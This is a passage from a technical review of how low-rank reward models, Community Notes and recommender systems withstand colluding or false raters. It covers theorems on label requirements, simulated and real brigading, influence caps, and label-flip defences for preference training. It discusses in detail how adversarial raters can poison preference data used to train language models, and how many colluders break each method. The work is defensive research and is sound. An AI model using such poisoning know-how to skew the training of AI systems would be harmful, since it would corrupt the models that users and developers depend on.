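which is meant to lie just above the strength that random errors in the separate fits could produce. With 4,096 features, 1,250 raters and 4,103 ratings each, it is 0.08. Each honest group of 200 has a strength of 0.40 and the colluders' direction has 0.45, so the method keeps all six.

Next, it refits each rater using only the kept directions, which leaves six unknown weights per rater instead of 4,096. Each honest rater's weights are fitted to that rater's own labels, so the weight on the colluders' direction comes out near zero. The colluders widen the set of possible tastes, but they cannot pull an honest rater's weights towards a value they choose as long as that set contains the honest tastes.

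Finally, the method fits all 4,096 weights again, with a penalty proportional to the distance from the previous estimate. The estimate changes only if a rater's labels contradict it strongly enough to outweigh the penalty. This step protects a sincere rater whose taste is too rare to pass the threshold. In the example, a group of eight or fewer like-minded raters would fall below the threshold, so this step would rely on each member's own labels.

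The method does not need to know the rank or the number of adversarial raters, and the theorem allows any adversarial share below 1. It requires that the honest tastes be strong enough to pass the threshold and that each rater supply at least

$$\ell\ge C\,(d+\log R)$$

labels, for some constant C.

#### Why the feature dimension sets the cost

The requirement comes from fitting each rater separately at the start. With fewer than d numerical ratings, infinitely many weight vectors fit a rater's answers. If a rater instead makes at most d comparisons with linearly independent feature differences, some weight vector agrees with every answer, even if the rater answered at random. Scaling up that vector always makes the answers more probable, so logistic regression has no finite solution.

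With 4,096 features and 1,250 raters, d + log R is 4,103. Even if C were 1, the organiser would need 5.1 million labels. The number of raters hardly affects how many labels each rater must provide, because a million raters would raise d + log R only to 4,110.

If all raters are honest, each needs to make far fewer comparisons. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier theorem for raters with shared features and personal weights, which requires a number of comparisons per rater proportional to rd/R + r, apart from a logarithmic factor. For 1,000 honest raters and rank 5, that is about 25, so the robust method needs roughly 160 times as many, ignoring constants and the required accuracy. The robust method also needs about a thousand times as many as the 3.8 comparisons per person in Bose and colleagues' largest test with real people. Of the real raters in these tests, only the five workers who made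 5,373 comparisons each come close to meeting the robust method's requirement.

### The cost of keeping the adversaries' directions

Because the method of Huang and colleagues keeps the adversaries' directions as well as the honest ones, every honest rater has to spend labels on ruling them out. Let r_a be the number of dimensions that the adversarial raters' weight vectors span, and n the number of honest raters. If the honest raters' tastes lie in exactly the same r-dimensional space and are about equally strong, the error for an honest rater is at most of the order of

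$$\sqrt{\frac{K}{\ell}}+\sqrt{\frac{rd}{\ell n}}+\sqrt{\frac{r}{\ell}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log R}{\ell}}\qquad\text{with}\quad K=\min(r+r_a,\ d,\ R)$$

or the error from fitting the rater alone, if that is smaller. Every term now shrinks as raters give more labels, unlike √(rε) in the earlier bound. But K grows with the number of directions the adversaries use. The 250 adversarial raters in the running example can span at most 250 dimensions, which makes K at most 255.

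The table shows the error as a percentage of the error from fitting each rater separately, with 1,000 honest raters, rank 5, 4,096 features, and all constants set to 1.

| Adversarial raters | Dimensions they span | K | Error compared with fitting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 18% |
| 250 | 1 | 6 | 19% |
| 250 | 250 | 255 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 64% |
| 4,000 | 1 | 6 | 19% |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,005 | 100% |

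Although the 4,000 adversarial raters are 80% of the crowd, they do almost no damage by this measure when they all submit the same weight vector. Pooling no longer helps if their vectors spread out over 4,000 dimensions. Manipulator Pursuit had the opposite weakness, since it easily flagged raters who entered random numbers but was vulnerable to colluders who agreed with one another.

Adversaries who spread out need longer weight vectors. At 4,103 ratings per rater, a direction that only one rater uses passes the threshold only if that rater's weight vector is about three times as long as an honest rater's. But adversarial raters can easily produce long vectors by giving extreme ratings or by answering comparisons with perfect consistency.

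The benefit of pooling also depends on d. With 768 features, as in the small version of GPT-2, 250 adversarial raters in 250 dimensions would leave the error at 82% of what fitting alone gives, instead of 40%. Pooling can reduce the error more when the feature vector is larger, but the organiser has to collect more labels from everyone before pooling begins.

Adversaries can also lie about one subject, such as a product they want the language model to recommend, and copy an honest rater's preferences on everything else. This adds only one direction, but the learner then has to determine from each honest rater's own labels that the rater does not share the false preference. If the product appears in one comparison in 500, a rater with 4,103 comparisons has seen it about eight times, which is weak evidence. The theorem excludes this difficulty by assuming that responses vary enough in every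 direction.

#### Simulations with up to 80% adversarial tasks

Huang and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated tasks with numerical answers, raising the adversarial share from 0 to 80% in steps of five percentage points. In one setting, each task had 150 answers and 80 features, and the honest weight vectors spanned ten dimensions. In another, each task had 100 answers and 50 features, and the honest vectors spanned five. The adversarial vectors were drawn from a range ten times as wide as the honest ones, but they spanned only as many dimensions as the honest ones in both settings.

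Their method had a smaller error than separate fitting at every adversarial share. The method of Tian and colleagues, which was given the true rank and adversarial share, lost its advantage once about 10% of the tasks were adversarial. Without its final correction, it became much worse than separate fitting.

The new method works best against adversaries like these, which span few dimensions. In a harder test with 80 features, the honest vectors spanned five dimensions and the adversarial ones could span up to 65. The method still did better than separate fitting, but its advantage shrank as the adversarial share rose and more adversarial directions passed the threshold.

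Another test used adversarial vectors whose lengths were about a tenth of the honest range. The method then ignored their directions and recovered the true rank. Tian and colleagues' method did worse once more than half the tasks were adversarial, because its step for shortening the longest vectors shortened the honest ones.

Adding more raters helped only up to a point. As the number of tasks rose from 25 to 190, with half of them adversarial, the error fell at first and then levelled off. More raters make the estimates of the shared directions more precise, but each rater's weight on every kept direction must still be estimated from that rater's own answers.

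The simulated adversaries had random weight vectors orthogonal to those of every honest rater. They did not try to imitate honest raters, so the tests provide little evidence about colluders who lie about only one subject.

### Using fewer features

An organiser could collect far fewer ratings by describing each response with fewer numbers. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues used the scores from ten existing reward models as features. With d = 10 and 1,250 raters, d + log R is about 17, and 170 numerical ratings per person would give an error of about 0.32, the same as 41,000 ratings per person with 4,096 features. The organiser could then fit each rater separately, so adversarial raters could not affect anyone else's predictions. But using so few features works only if the ten scores capture what people care about. If none of them reflects brevity, the model cannot learn that Carla prefers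 short answers, however many labels she gives.

LoRe trains its basis functions on one group of raters and estimates only weights for newcomers, so the organiser could train the basis functions only on people known to be honest. A newcomer's labels would then affect nobody else, and a few would be enough to estimate the newcomer's weights. The largest test by Bose and colleagues trained the basis functions on about 2,500 comparisons from 643 people, which a company could plausibly collect from verified raters. Newcomers whose tastes were missing from the verified group would get poor predictions, so the choice of whom to verify matters as much as it does for other trusted labels.

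Huang and colleagues analyse a similar two-stage scheme, in which a newcomer's model reuses directions learned from an unverified crowd. Their theorem still requires at least order d labels from the newcomer, because it also guarantees doing no worse than a model fitted to that person's labels alone.

### Scoring responses unlike the rated ones

These theorems bound the error in a rater's weights. If a new response resembles the rated ones, a small error in the weights causes only a small error in its score. But reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, and these may differ greatly from any the raters saw, so a small error in one weight can cause a large error in the score.

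Liu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both deal with this through pessimism, which means training the language model to do well under the least favourable reward function that is plausible given the comparisons. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, all methods did worse when most comparisons involved the same two responses, but the pessimistic low-rank method declined least. The range of plausible reward functions allows for honest raters' random errors. If adversarial labels have shifted the estimate itself, the range may not contain an honest rater's true preferences, and pessimism gives no guarantee.

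### What remains unproved for comparisons

The error bounds above are for numerical ratings. Tian and colleagues show that their bound also holds for comparisons under extra conditions, including that honest raters' choices are not nearly certain. The simpler of their two methods needs on the order of d + log R comparisons per rater. The other needs about r times as many, or roughly 20,500 at rank 5 with 4,096 features, ignoring constant factors. The adversarial share must still be below a small constant divided by r, so the running example's 20% is too high.

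Huang and colleagues write that their method also applies beyond linear regression if the organiser adjusts the threshold, but they prove their error bound only for the linear case. A proof for comparisons would have to bound the errors from separate logistic fits. In linear regression, the errors from separate fits average out across raters, so the threshold can fall as more raters join. Logistic fits also have a systematic error when a rater gives only a small multiple of d comparisons, and adding raters does not remove it. The proof would also have to handle adversarial raters whose perfectly consistent answers produce weight vectors of unlimited length.

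There appears to be no published theorem for comparisons that covers the case where a fifth of raters are adversarial and honest tastes span five dimensions. The existing results also take the features as given. When a developer uses the same raters' labels to adjust the reward model's internal parameters, as Liu and colleagues do, adversarial raters can influence the features, and neither robust theorem covers this.

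## How do low-rank rating systems fare against colluding raters in practice?

The best-documented case is Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X (formerly Twitter). It fits a low-rank model to ratings from more than a million volunteers, who choose what they rate. In simulations, its algorithm broke down when between 12% and 20% of raters were dishonest. On real data, fewer than ten coordinated ratings would have been enough to get some weak notes published.

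### How Community Notes decides what to show

X launched Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers, called contributors, write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026), contributors must have been active on X for at least six months and have a verified phone number and a clean record. X says a note appears publicly only if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful.

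The notes are the items here. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give the formula that the algorithm uses to predict rater j's rating of note i. In letters that don't clash with this report's notation, it is

$$c+a_j+q_i+v_jz_i$$

Here c is the general level of all ratings, a_j is the rater's leniency, and q_i is the note's helpfulness. The rater's viewpoint v_j and the note's slant z_i are each a positive or negative number, and their product is large when they match. A table built from this formula has rank at most 3.

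Suppose c is 0.17 and two equally lenient camps (a_j = 0) have viewpoints of 0.5 and −0.5. For a note with helpfulness 0.1 and slant 1, the model predicts ratings of 0.77 from the first camp and −0.23 from the second. For a note with helpfulness 0.5 and no slant, it predicts 0.67 from both. If only the first camp rates the notes, the slanted one has the higher average. But X's basic rule is to publish a note only if its helpfulness (q_i) is above 0.4 and its slant (z_i) is between −0.5 and 0.5, so only the unslanted note qualifies.

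The algorithm finds these numbers by minimising the squared prediction error plus a penalty on the square of each number. The penalty is five times as heavy on helpfulness as on slant, so when a shared viewpoint and real helpfulness would explain the ratings equally well, the fit favours the shared viewpoint.

The model uses a filter against adversarial raters, whereas Manipulator Pursuit has a separate table of corrections for them. If fewer than two thirds of a rater's ratings match the algorithm's verdicts on the notes, the algorithm discards all of that rater's ratings. According to *Contributor scores*, a page of Community Notes' documentation, only ratings made before a note received its verdict count towards a rater's record. Otherwise, raters could improve their records by copying verdicts.

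### A simulation with known answers

Because nobody knows which real contributors are honest or which notes deserve publication, Truong and colleagues simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters with known characteristics and ran X's open-source code on their ratings. The 1,839,726 simulated ratings, about 92 per note and 171 per rater, cover 0.86% of the possible rater-note pairs. The distributions of ratings per note and per rater followed X's data, as did the mix of ratings, about 60% of which were "helpful".

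The algorithm made many mistakes even when every rater was honest. It missed only 1.3% of the notes that deserved publication in a small test where 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, but at least 30–40% when ratings were realistically sparse. The notes also varied more in helpfulness in the sparse test, so sparsity may not explain the whole difference. When honest raters differed widely in leniency, the algorithm missed more than 80% of the notes that deserved publication. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of the notes it published did not deserve publication.

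Truong and colleagues then made some of the raters dishonest. Indiscriminate bad raters gave low ratings to every note that deserved publication, while coordinated ones did so only when the note had a particular slant, as partisans might to protect their own side's posts from correction.

| Bad raters | Share at breakdown | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | about 12% | No deserving note appears |
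| Coordinated | about 20% | No deserving note with the targeted slant appears |

The system breaks down when the share of coordinated raters reaches the adversarial share in the running example. Coordinated raters began to do noticeable damage when they made up about 5% of raters. When they made up 20%, the algorithm published about 1% of the notes they targeted, down from about 20%, while other notes were hardly affected.

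These figures are for honest raters who are not polarised and who rate notes from both sides equally often. Truong and colleagues also varied these conditions and found that coordinated raters had to make up between 5% and 19% of all raters to suppress 90% of the deserving notes they targeted. The attack tended to be easier when honest raters preferred to rate notes from one side, whether their own or the other.

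A sudden drop in published notes from one side could warn the platform of an attack. But the platform would need to know which side each note belongs to, and the algorithm's estimates of slant can be inaccurate.

#### Why the filter stops working

The filter compares each rater's ratings with verdicts that the raters themselves helped produce. When there are few bad raters, their ratings disagree with the verdicts, and the filter removes nearly all of them. Once indiscriminate bad raters make up about 12% of raters, they change the verdicts to match their own ratings, so the filter keeps them.

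Truong and colleagues attribute the algorithm's vulnerability to this failure, but their other tests suggest it is not the main cause. When they switched the filter off, both kinds of bad rater did about as much damage as before. Even when the filter works against coordinated raters, most of the people it removes are honest.

The model's low rank may explain the breakdown better. Bad raters disagree with everyone else in a consistent pattern, and the model has only one dimension for disagreement. If there are enough bad raters, their disagreement with the honest raters becomes the strongest pattern in the data, and that dimension captures it. The algorithm would then treat the bad raters as a second point of view, and the notes they attack would look one-sided.

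This is an inference, but it fits the results. Above about 15% coordinated raters, the estimated slants of all notes quickly stop reflecting the true ones. Indiscriminate raters lie about twice as many notes as coordinated ones, which would explain why fewer of them are needed to cause the breakdown. Colluders can displace an honest taste in the same way in Tian and colleagues' method, which keeps a fixed number of directions.

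### Attacks on single notes

Real attackers can choose their targets, unlike the simulated ones, who rated notes at random. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The account behind the claim then asked its 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful. The note lost its status about a day later, but the timing does not prove that the appeal was responsible, because other contributors could also rate the note. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, found at least twenty other such appeals from that Telegram channel and one other.

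Colluders can also try to get a bad note published. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Gaming Consensus*, using X's data. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes. The model infers a contributor's viewpoint entirely from past ratings, so it can't distinguish real agreement between opposing camps from false agreement.

For notes less than two weeks old, they estimated how many extra ratings would lift each note's helpfulness score above 0.4. They ran the calculation offline, so it didn't affect the live site. The table shows the share of notes that would need fewer than ten extra ratings, assuming either a narrower or a wider range of viewpoints that colluding accounts could appear to have.

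| Original score | Narrower range | Wider range |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter of notes) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all notes under the bar) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

Such a small group could therefore often move mediocre notes, but not the worst ones. Notes that already had many ratings tended to be harder to move. Selvam and colleagues also proved that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score, which they call an undesirable property.

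These figures describe the core model without X's other safeguards. X looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. A bad note that appears also attracts more ratings, which may remove it. But Selvam and colleagues used an approximate search, so the true number of ratings needed may be lower for some notes.

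#### Checking against ratings the platform asked for

Selvam and colleagues developed a further defence, which X has deployed. Contributors can still rate whatever notes they like, but X also asks them to rate particular ones, through notifications and a feed of notes that need attention. It computes a second score from these solicited ratings alone. If the two scores differ by too much, X doesn't show the note as helpful.

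This check recovers part of the protection of random assignment, because colluders can't choose which notes X asks them to rate. If X asked a random 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts to have the same number in the sample. That estimate comes from a simple cost model, not from attacks on the live system. The check also needs enough solicited ratings to give a reliable score, and a misleading post can spread quickly while X collects them.

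The defence can keep a bad note from appearing, but it does not restore a good note that colluders have voted down. Voting down good notes was the aim of both the Telegram appeals and the bad raters in the simulation.

### Giving more weight to informative raters

Once the standard model has allowed for leniency and viewpoint, it gives every remaining rater equal influence on a note's helpfulness score. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, add one number per rater, written here as b_j:

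$$c+a_j+b_jq_i+v_jz_i$$

b_j resembles the reliability score for pairwise comparisons in BoRaEM but cannot be negative. Setting b_j to 1 for every rater gives the standard model. The new table still has rank at most 3, so the model becomes more flexible without another taste dimension.

To estimate b_j, the algorithm subtracts the general level, the rater's leniency and the effect of viewpoint from each of the rater's ratings, then checks how closely the remainders follow the notes' estimated helpfulness. Someone who answers at random gets a low b_j, as does a partisan whose ratings depend only on viewpoint. A penalty keeps b_j close to 1 until there is enough evidence to move it.

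Goyal and colleagues found that a more obvious approach, trusting the raters whose answers the model predicts best, gives the most weight to ideological extremists, because a rater who always supports one side is very easy to predict.

Goyal and colleagues fitted the new model to 45 million ratings of 365,431 notes by 412,381 raters, from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. Raters differed modestly: the median rater kept about the standard weight, and the bottom 1% had less than half of it. The differences also appeared stable. When they split each rater's ratings into two random halves and estimated the rater's sensitivity to helpfulness from each, the two estimates had a correlation of 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings, but only 0.33 for those with 20 to 50.

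#### Fewer ratings for the same accuracy

The new model needed 26–40% fewer ratings per note to match the standard model's accuracy. The reduction was 27% when the standard model had 20 ratings and 40% when it had 160. This matters because most notes never collect enough agreement to get a verdict. In the data Selvam and colleagues used, 88% of notes still had the status "needs more ratings".

Goyal and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing each model's early estimates with its own later ones, because the true helpfulness of real notes is unknown. A model that quickly settled on wrong answers would do well on this test, so they also generated artificial ratings with known answers, in which bad raters ignored helpfulness.

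| Share of bad raters | Error, standard model | Error, new model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.107 | 0.101 |
| 20% | 0.156 | 0.125 |
| 50% | 0.324 | 0.204 |

Error here is mean squared error, on a scale where the true scores have a variance of 1. When half of the raters were bad, the new model's error was about 37% lower. But the bad raters followed their viewpoint, answered at random or always gave the same answer, and did not collude against particular notes.

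#### Less protection against coordinated groups

In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues simulated coordination on the real data by forming 100 groups of raters with similar viewpoints. Each group gave the lowest rating to a set of highly rated notes from the opposing side that already had at least 200 ratings each. The table shows the average squared change in the targeted notes' scores, in units of the variance of all scores.

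| Raters per group | Attackers as a share of all raters | Change, standard model | Change, new model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.089 | 0.082 | 8.2% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 0.146 | 0.104 | 28.9% |
| 40 | 1.0% | 0.235 | 0.144 | 38.8% |
| 80 | 1.9% | 0.329 | 0.226 | 31.4% |

Squaring these changes makes the improvement look larger than it is. In the largest attack, the typical shift in a score fell 17%, from about 0.57 standard deviations to about 0.48. A colluding group of fewer than 2% of all raters could still move the scores of well-established notes by almost half a standard deviation.

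The attackers in this experiment were real raters with at least 50 earlier ratings, which means many had good records. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could build a reputation on many notes and then exploit it on a few. A large enough group could also shift the helpfulness estimates that the algorithm uses to evaluate every rater.

### Careless raters are easier to handle

Methods that rate the raters do much better when bad labels are random. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, adapt a theory from educational testing, in which a person's chance of answering correctly depends on their ability and on the difficulty of the question. With A_j for ability, D_i for difficulty and k_i for how sharply item i separates able people from others, the chance is

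$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-k_i(A_j-D_i)}}$$

The terms k_iA_j − k_iD_i in the exponent form a table of rank at most 2, so this is also a low-rank model. Because the right answers are unknown, unlike in an ordinary test, the algorithm starts from the majority's answers, then alternately estimates abilities and difficulties and updates the answers.

Wullschleger and colleagues tested a version that also learns which categories each person confuses. They used about 10,500 animal photographs from 15 easily confused classes. Twenty people had labelled the photographs, with about five labels for each. They replaced all the labels from up to half of these people with random ones.

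A few random annotators did little harm to any method, including majority vote. As their number grew, the more elaborate methods gained a larger advantage over majority vote. Dawid-Skene, an older method that estimates how often each annotator mistakes one category for another, did better than the item-response models when there were few random annotators and worse when there were many.

Half of the annotators is a much larger share than the 12% that broke Community Notes, but random labels are a much weaker attack than collusion. With 15 classes, two people who answer at random choose the same wrong answer only about 6% of the time, whereas colluders can do so every time. Like other reliability scores, the ability score can also penalize someone for an unusual but sincere opinion, as Wullschleger and colleagues mention.

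### How the breakdown points compare with the theory

The theorem for raters who choose their own items rules out guaranteed recovery once the corruption ratio γ reaches 2p/(μr). In the simulation by Truong and colleagues, p is 0.0086 and the rank r of the underlying opinions is 3. Even with the incoherence μ at its best value of 1, the limit is about 0.0057, or roughly 60 colluders among 10,750 raters. Coordinated raters broke the algorithm when they made up 20% of the crowd, a γ of 0.25, which is about 44 times that limit.

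The Community Notes results do not contradict the theorem. The theorem's limit applies to the hardest possible table, with colluders who all choose the same item. The simulated bad raters received random notes, so assigned labelling is a better comparison. Under assigned labelling, the ceiling of 1/(r + 1) means that no method can always succeed once a quarter of all raters are adversarial. The measured breakdown points of 12% and 20% are below this ceiling, as is the 5–19% range for biased honest raters.

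The remaining gap does not measure how much a better algorithm could improve on these figures. The ceiling assumes that honest ratings are error-free, while the simulated raters made random mistakes and had only three possible answers. The theorems also concern exact recovery of the honest raters' tastes, while Community Notes only has to decide which notes pass a threshold, which can be easier than exact recovery when a note is far from the threshold and harder when it is close.

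The study by Selvam and colleagues is closer to the theorem's setting, because colluders can all rate the same note. In the full dataset that Truong and colleagues downloaded in June 2025, 1.15 million raters had given about 133 million ratings to 1.87 million notes. Those ratings fill only 0.006% of the table but average 71 per note. At rank 3 and incoherence 1, the theorem's limit is two thirds of that average, or about 47 colluders. Selvam and colleagues found that fewer than ten ratings would be enough for some notes.

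These figures are compatible because one algorithm can fail with fewer colluders than it takes to make every algorithm fail, especially on a note with few ratings or one close to the threshold.

Platform size affects the two kinds of attack differently. When Truong and colleagues enlarged their simulation from 20,000 notes to 100,000, keeping 25% of raters coordinated, the error rates barely changed, which suggests that an attack on the whole system needs a fixed share of raters. If that share is 12%, attacking a platform with 1.15 million raters would take about 138,000 accounts. An attack on one note only has to outweigh the other ratings on that note, however large the platform is.

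## Can the harm be limited without recovering the preferences?

The harm can be limited if the organiser accepts a guarantee about average performance. One approach limits how much adversarial raters can harm honest users. It can work even when most raters are adversarial, because it uses each honest user's own labels to decide which advice to follow. Another approach trains one shared model that tolerates false labels without identifying who gave them. The error it allows stays roughly proportional to the share of adversarial raters, and more labels do not remove it.

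### Limiting what honest users lose

Suppose a company has 1,000 reward models and wants to choose a suitable one for each user. Before each comparison, the system picks a model and uses it to predict which response the user will prefer. The user's answer shows which of the 1,000 models were right, so a single label tests all of them. *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016) studies this problem when users share their results and some may post false ones.

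The guarantee limits regret, which is the honest users' total loss minus the loss they would have had with the one model that suits them best as a group. If each wrong prediction costs 1, an average regret of 0.1 means being wrong 10 percentage points more often than that model. With J models, n honest users and k comparisons per user, the regret per honest user is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{k\left(\frac{\log J}{n}+\frac{H(\alpha)}{\alpha}\right)}\qquad\text{where}\quad H(\alpha)=\alpha\log\frac1\alpha+(1-\alpha)\log\frac1{1-\alpha}$$

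apart from a smaller term. The first part is the cost of finding the best model, which the honest users share. The second is the cost of not knowing who is honest. Total regret grows only with the square root of k, so the average per comparison shrinks as users answer more.

The table shows how many comparisons bring the average regret down to 0.1, with 1,000 models, 1,000 honest users and all constants set to 1.

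| Adversarial users | Honest share | Comparisons per honest user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 250 | 0.8 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 139 |
| 9,000 | 0.1 | 326 |
| Any number, each user working alone | | 691 |

Pooling still halves the number of comparisons when nine in ten users are adversarial. If only one user in several hundred were honest, the bound would be no better than the bound for a user working alone.

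A simpler pooled method would adjust each model's weight according to everyone's results, so colluders could drive down the weight of a good model. Christiano's algorithm also tracks whether each model beats the current mixture of models for each user. If a model doesn't, the algorithm gradually stops using it for that user, whose results then stop affecting the model's weight. Colluders can therefore lower a good model's weight only until the algorithm stops using that model for them.

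The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once. If the 1,000 honest users form five groups of 200 with different tastes, each group is 16% of the crowd, and about 278 comparisons per user are enough for each group to do nearly as well as it would with its own best model. The 250 adversarial users outnumber every group, which would rule out exact recovery.

This is possible because the algorithm doesn't have to decide who is honest or to fill in anyone's column. A user can therefore have low regret and still get poor predictions, if none of the 1,000 models suits them. Low regret also doesn't protect individual items. Item X appears in about one in 500 comparisons, so predicting all of them wrongly would add only 0.002 to a user's average regret.

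#### When users see only what they choose

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) covers settings where users learn only about the items they try, such as restaurants. Another system, or the users themselves, proposes one item at a time, and the protocol decides whether the user should accept it. The protocol starts by trusting every user-item pair, then slowly adjusts this trust as users report good and bad experiences.

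Honest users together earn almost as much as if they had known the good items in advance and accepted only those. With T proposals in total, N users and items, and payoffs between −1 and 1, the shortfall is at most on the order of N^(1/3)T^(2/3). In the running example, with constants set to 1, this bound is 0.33 per proposal for each honest user after 100 proposals each, and 0.15 after 1,000.

Part of this loss is unavoidable. Christiano proves that over k interactions per user, honest users may have to lose a total on the order of √k for each dishonest user to gather enough statistical evidence to identify that user. The protocol's bound is of order k^(2/3). At k = 1,000, √k is about 32 and k^(2/3) is 100.

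The protocol filters proposals but does not find the best item. A payoff of zero must mean the user is indifferent, so a good film counts as a loss if the user would otherwise have watched a great one. The protocol would give little help to someone choosing among hundreds of shops that sell the same product.

### How far false ratings can shift predictions

Yan and Van Roy (2018), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, study how much false ratings change a recommender's predictions for a new, honest user. Their main theorem covers "linear" algorithms, which learn a probability distribution over users' tastes. An algorithm is linear if the distribution it learns from all the data is a weighted average of those it would learn from the honest raters alone and from the adversarial raters alone, with weights 1 − ε and ε.

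The combined distribution then gives any sequence of ratings at least 1 − ε times the probability that the honest distribution gives it. Over a user's whole history, false data can therefore cost the predictions at most log(1/(1 − ε)) in log-probability, or 0.22 in total when a fifth of raters are adversarial. Spread over ℓ ratings, this limits the typical (root-mean-square) change in a prediction, on a scale from 0 to 1, to

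$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2\ell}\log\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

To keep this change below 0.05, the new user has to rate the following number of items:

| Adversarial share | Ratings by the new user |
|---|---|
| 10% | 22 |
| 20% | 45 |
| 50% | 139 |
| 90% | 461 |

Colluders may know the algorithm, the honest ratings and the order in which the new user rates items. As in Christiano's result, honest raters need not be a majority, because the user's own ratings increasingly favour the honest part of the data.

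The theorem compares the algorithm's predictions with those it would have made from honest data, not with the truth, so an algorithm that always predicts 0.5 would satisfy it perfectly. The entire change in predictions can also fall on one item. At an adversarial share of 20%, the formula allows a change of 0.33 on a single item, however many others the user has rated.

Nearest-neighbour methods, which copy the ratings of similar users, have no such protection. Yan and Van Roy construct a case in which half the data is false and the typical change stays at 0.24 however much the user rates, because every honest neighbour has an equally similar false one. They also tested three methods on Netflix ratings of 500 films, using 4,000 real accounts and up to 4,000 false ones. The false accounts gave half the films top marks and imitated ordinary ratings for the rest. A linear method and an approximately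 linear one stayed within the theoretical limit, while the nearest-neighbour method far exceeded it.

Some low-rank methods may share this robustness. According to Yan and Van Roy, principal component analysis becomes approximately linear on large datasets under certain assumptions, and it was relatively robust in earlier tests. But their theorem for approximately linear methods assumes that adversarial raters' columns are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, so it doesn't cover colluders who react to honest ratings.

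### Capping each rater's influence

An organiser who wants to protect individual items can cap how much any one rater can change an item's score. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) requires that removing one rater changes no item's final score by more than a chosen amount L. A group of F colluders can then shift a score by at most FL, even on an item that no honest rater has labelled.

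Neither the average nor the median has this property, since a lone rater determines both. Allouah and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the median. For an item with ratings x_j, the score is the z that minimises

$$\frac{z^2}{2L}+\sum_j|z-x_j|$$

Each rating pulls the score towards itself with the same force, however extreme the rating is, and the first term pulls the score back towards 0 in proportion to its distance from 0. One rater can therefore move the score by at most L. With L = 0.1, a single rating of 1 gives a score of 0.1, and it takes ten such ratings to reach 1.

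Raters also use scales differently, so the full method, Mehestan, first puts everyone on a common scale. It compares the gaps between two raters' scores for the same items. If Ana's scores for two answers are 20 apart and Ben's are 10 apart, that is evidence for doubling Ben's scale. The method combines such evidence using a capped average, so that colluders can't distort the scales either.

If all raters agree apart from their scales, and every pair of raters has scored at least two items in common that both of them tell apart, Mehestan recovers the shared scores once each item has more than

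$$\frac{8}{L}\left(\frac{\text{largest gap between two items' scores}}{\text{smallest non-zero gap}}\right)^2$$

raters. The final scores span a range of at least 1. Suppose the organiser wants to stop 250 colluders from shifting any score by more than 0.1. L must then be 0.0004, and the formula requires 20,000 raters per item even if items are only ever good or bad. The running example has 1,250 raters in all. A larger crowd would not help if the adversarial share stayed the same, because L would have to shrink as the number of colluders grew. At this level of protection, the requirement fits within the crowd only when fewer than about 1.25% of raters are adversarial.

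The recovery guarantee also assumes that no rater is adversarial. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no method with such a cap can always recover preferences that a majority of raters share but others do not. If so, an organiser has to choose between protecting items with few ratings and following the honest majority.

In a simulation with 150 raters and 300 items, honest raters scored about 8% of the items and malicious raters scored all of them identically. Setting L to 0.1 made Mehestan noticeably more robust than leaving influence uncapped, and it reduced accuracy only slightly when every rater was honest.

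The cap can differ between users. Yan and Van Roy describe an earlier mechanism in which users earn influence by giving ratings that later evidence confirms. This limits the total distortion from any finite number of manipulators, but it also loses information, because honest newcomers get little weight until they have built up a record.

### Training one model on partly false labels

A developer who needs one reward model for everyone can try to tolerate a limited number of false labels. In the usual theory, an adversary can flip any K of N comparisons, reversing which response is marked as preferred.

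If each of R raters gives ℓ labels, the adversarial raters give εRℓ of the N = Rℓ labels, so the budget K is at most εN. At 100 labels per rater, that is 25,000 of the 125,000 labels in the running example. K can be far larger if workloads are unequal. The bound also assumes that raters are assigned their questions, because flipping a label changes the answer but not which question was asked.

#### Removing the most influential comparisons

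Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, defend direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, against flipped labels. Their theory covers models that compute a preference from fixed features. Flipping a label in such a model changes the training gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the model) by a fixed amount that depends on how much the two responses' features differ. The developer can calculate this amount, the pair's impact, before training and without knowing whether the label is true.

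Their main method, Trim-K, deletes the K pairs with the greatest impact. Some of them will be honest, and some false labels will survive, but the survivors have less leverage. Let s₁ be the greatest impact, s₂ the next, and so on. For any K flips, the average gradient differs from the one on clean data by at most

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(K s_{K+1}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_j\right)+\frac{K s_{K+1}}{N-K}$$

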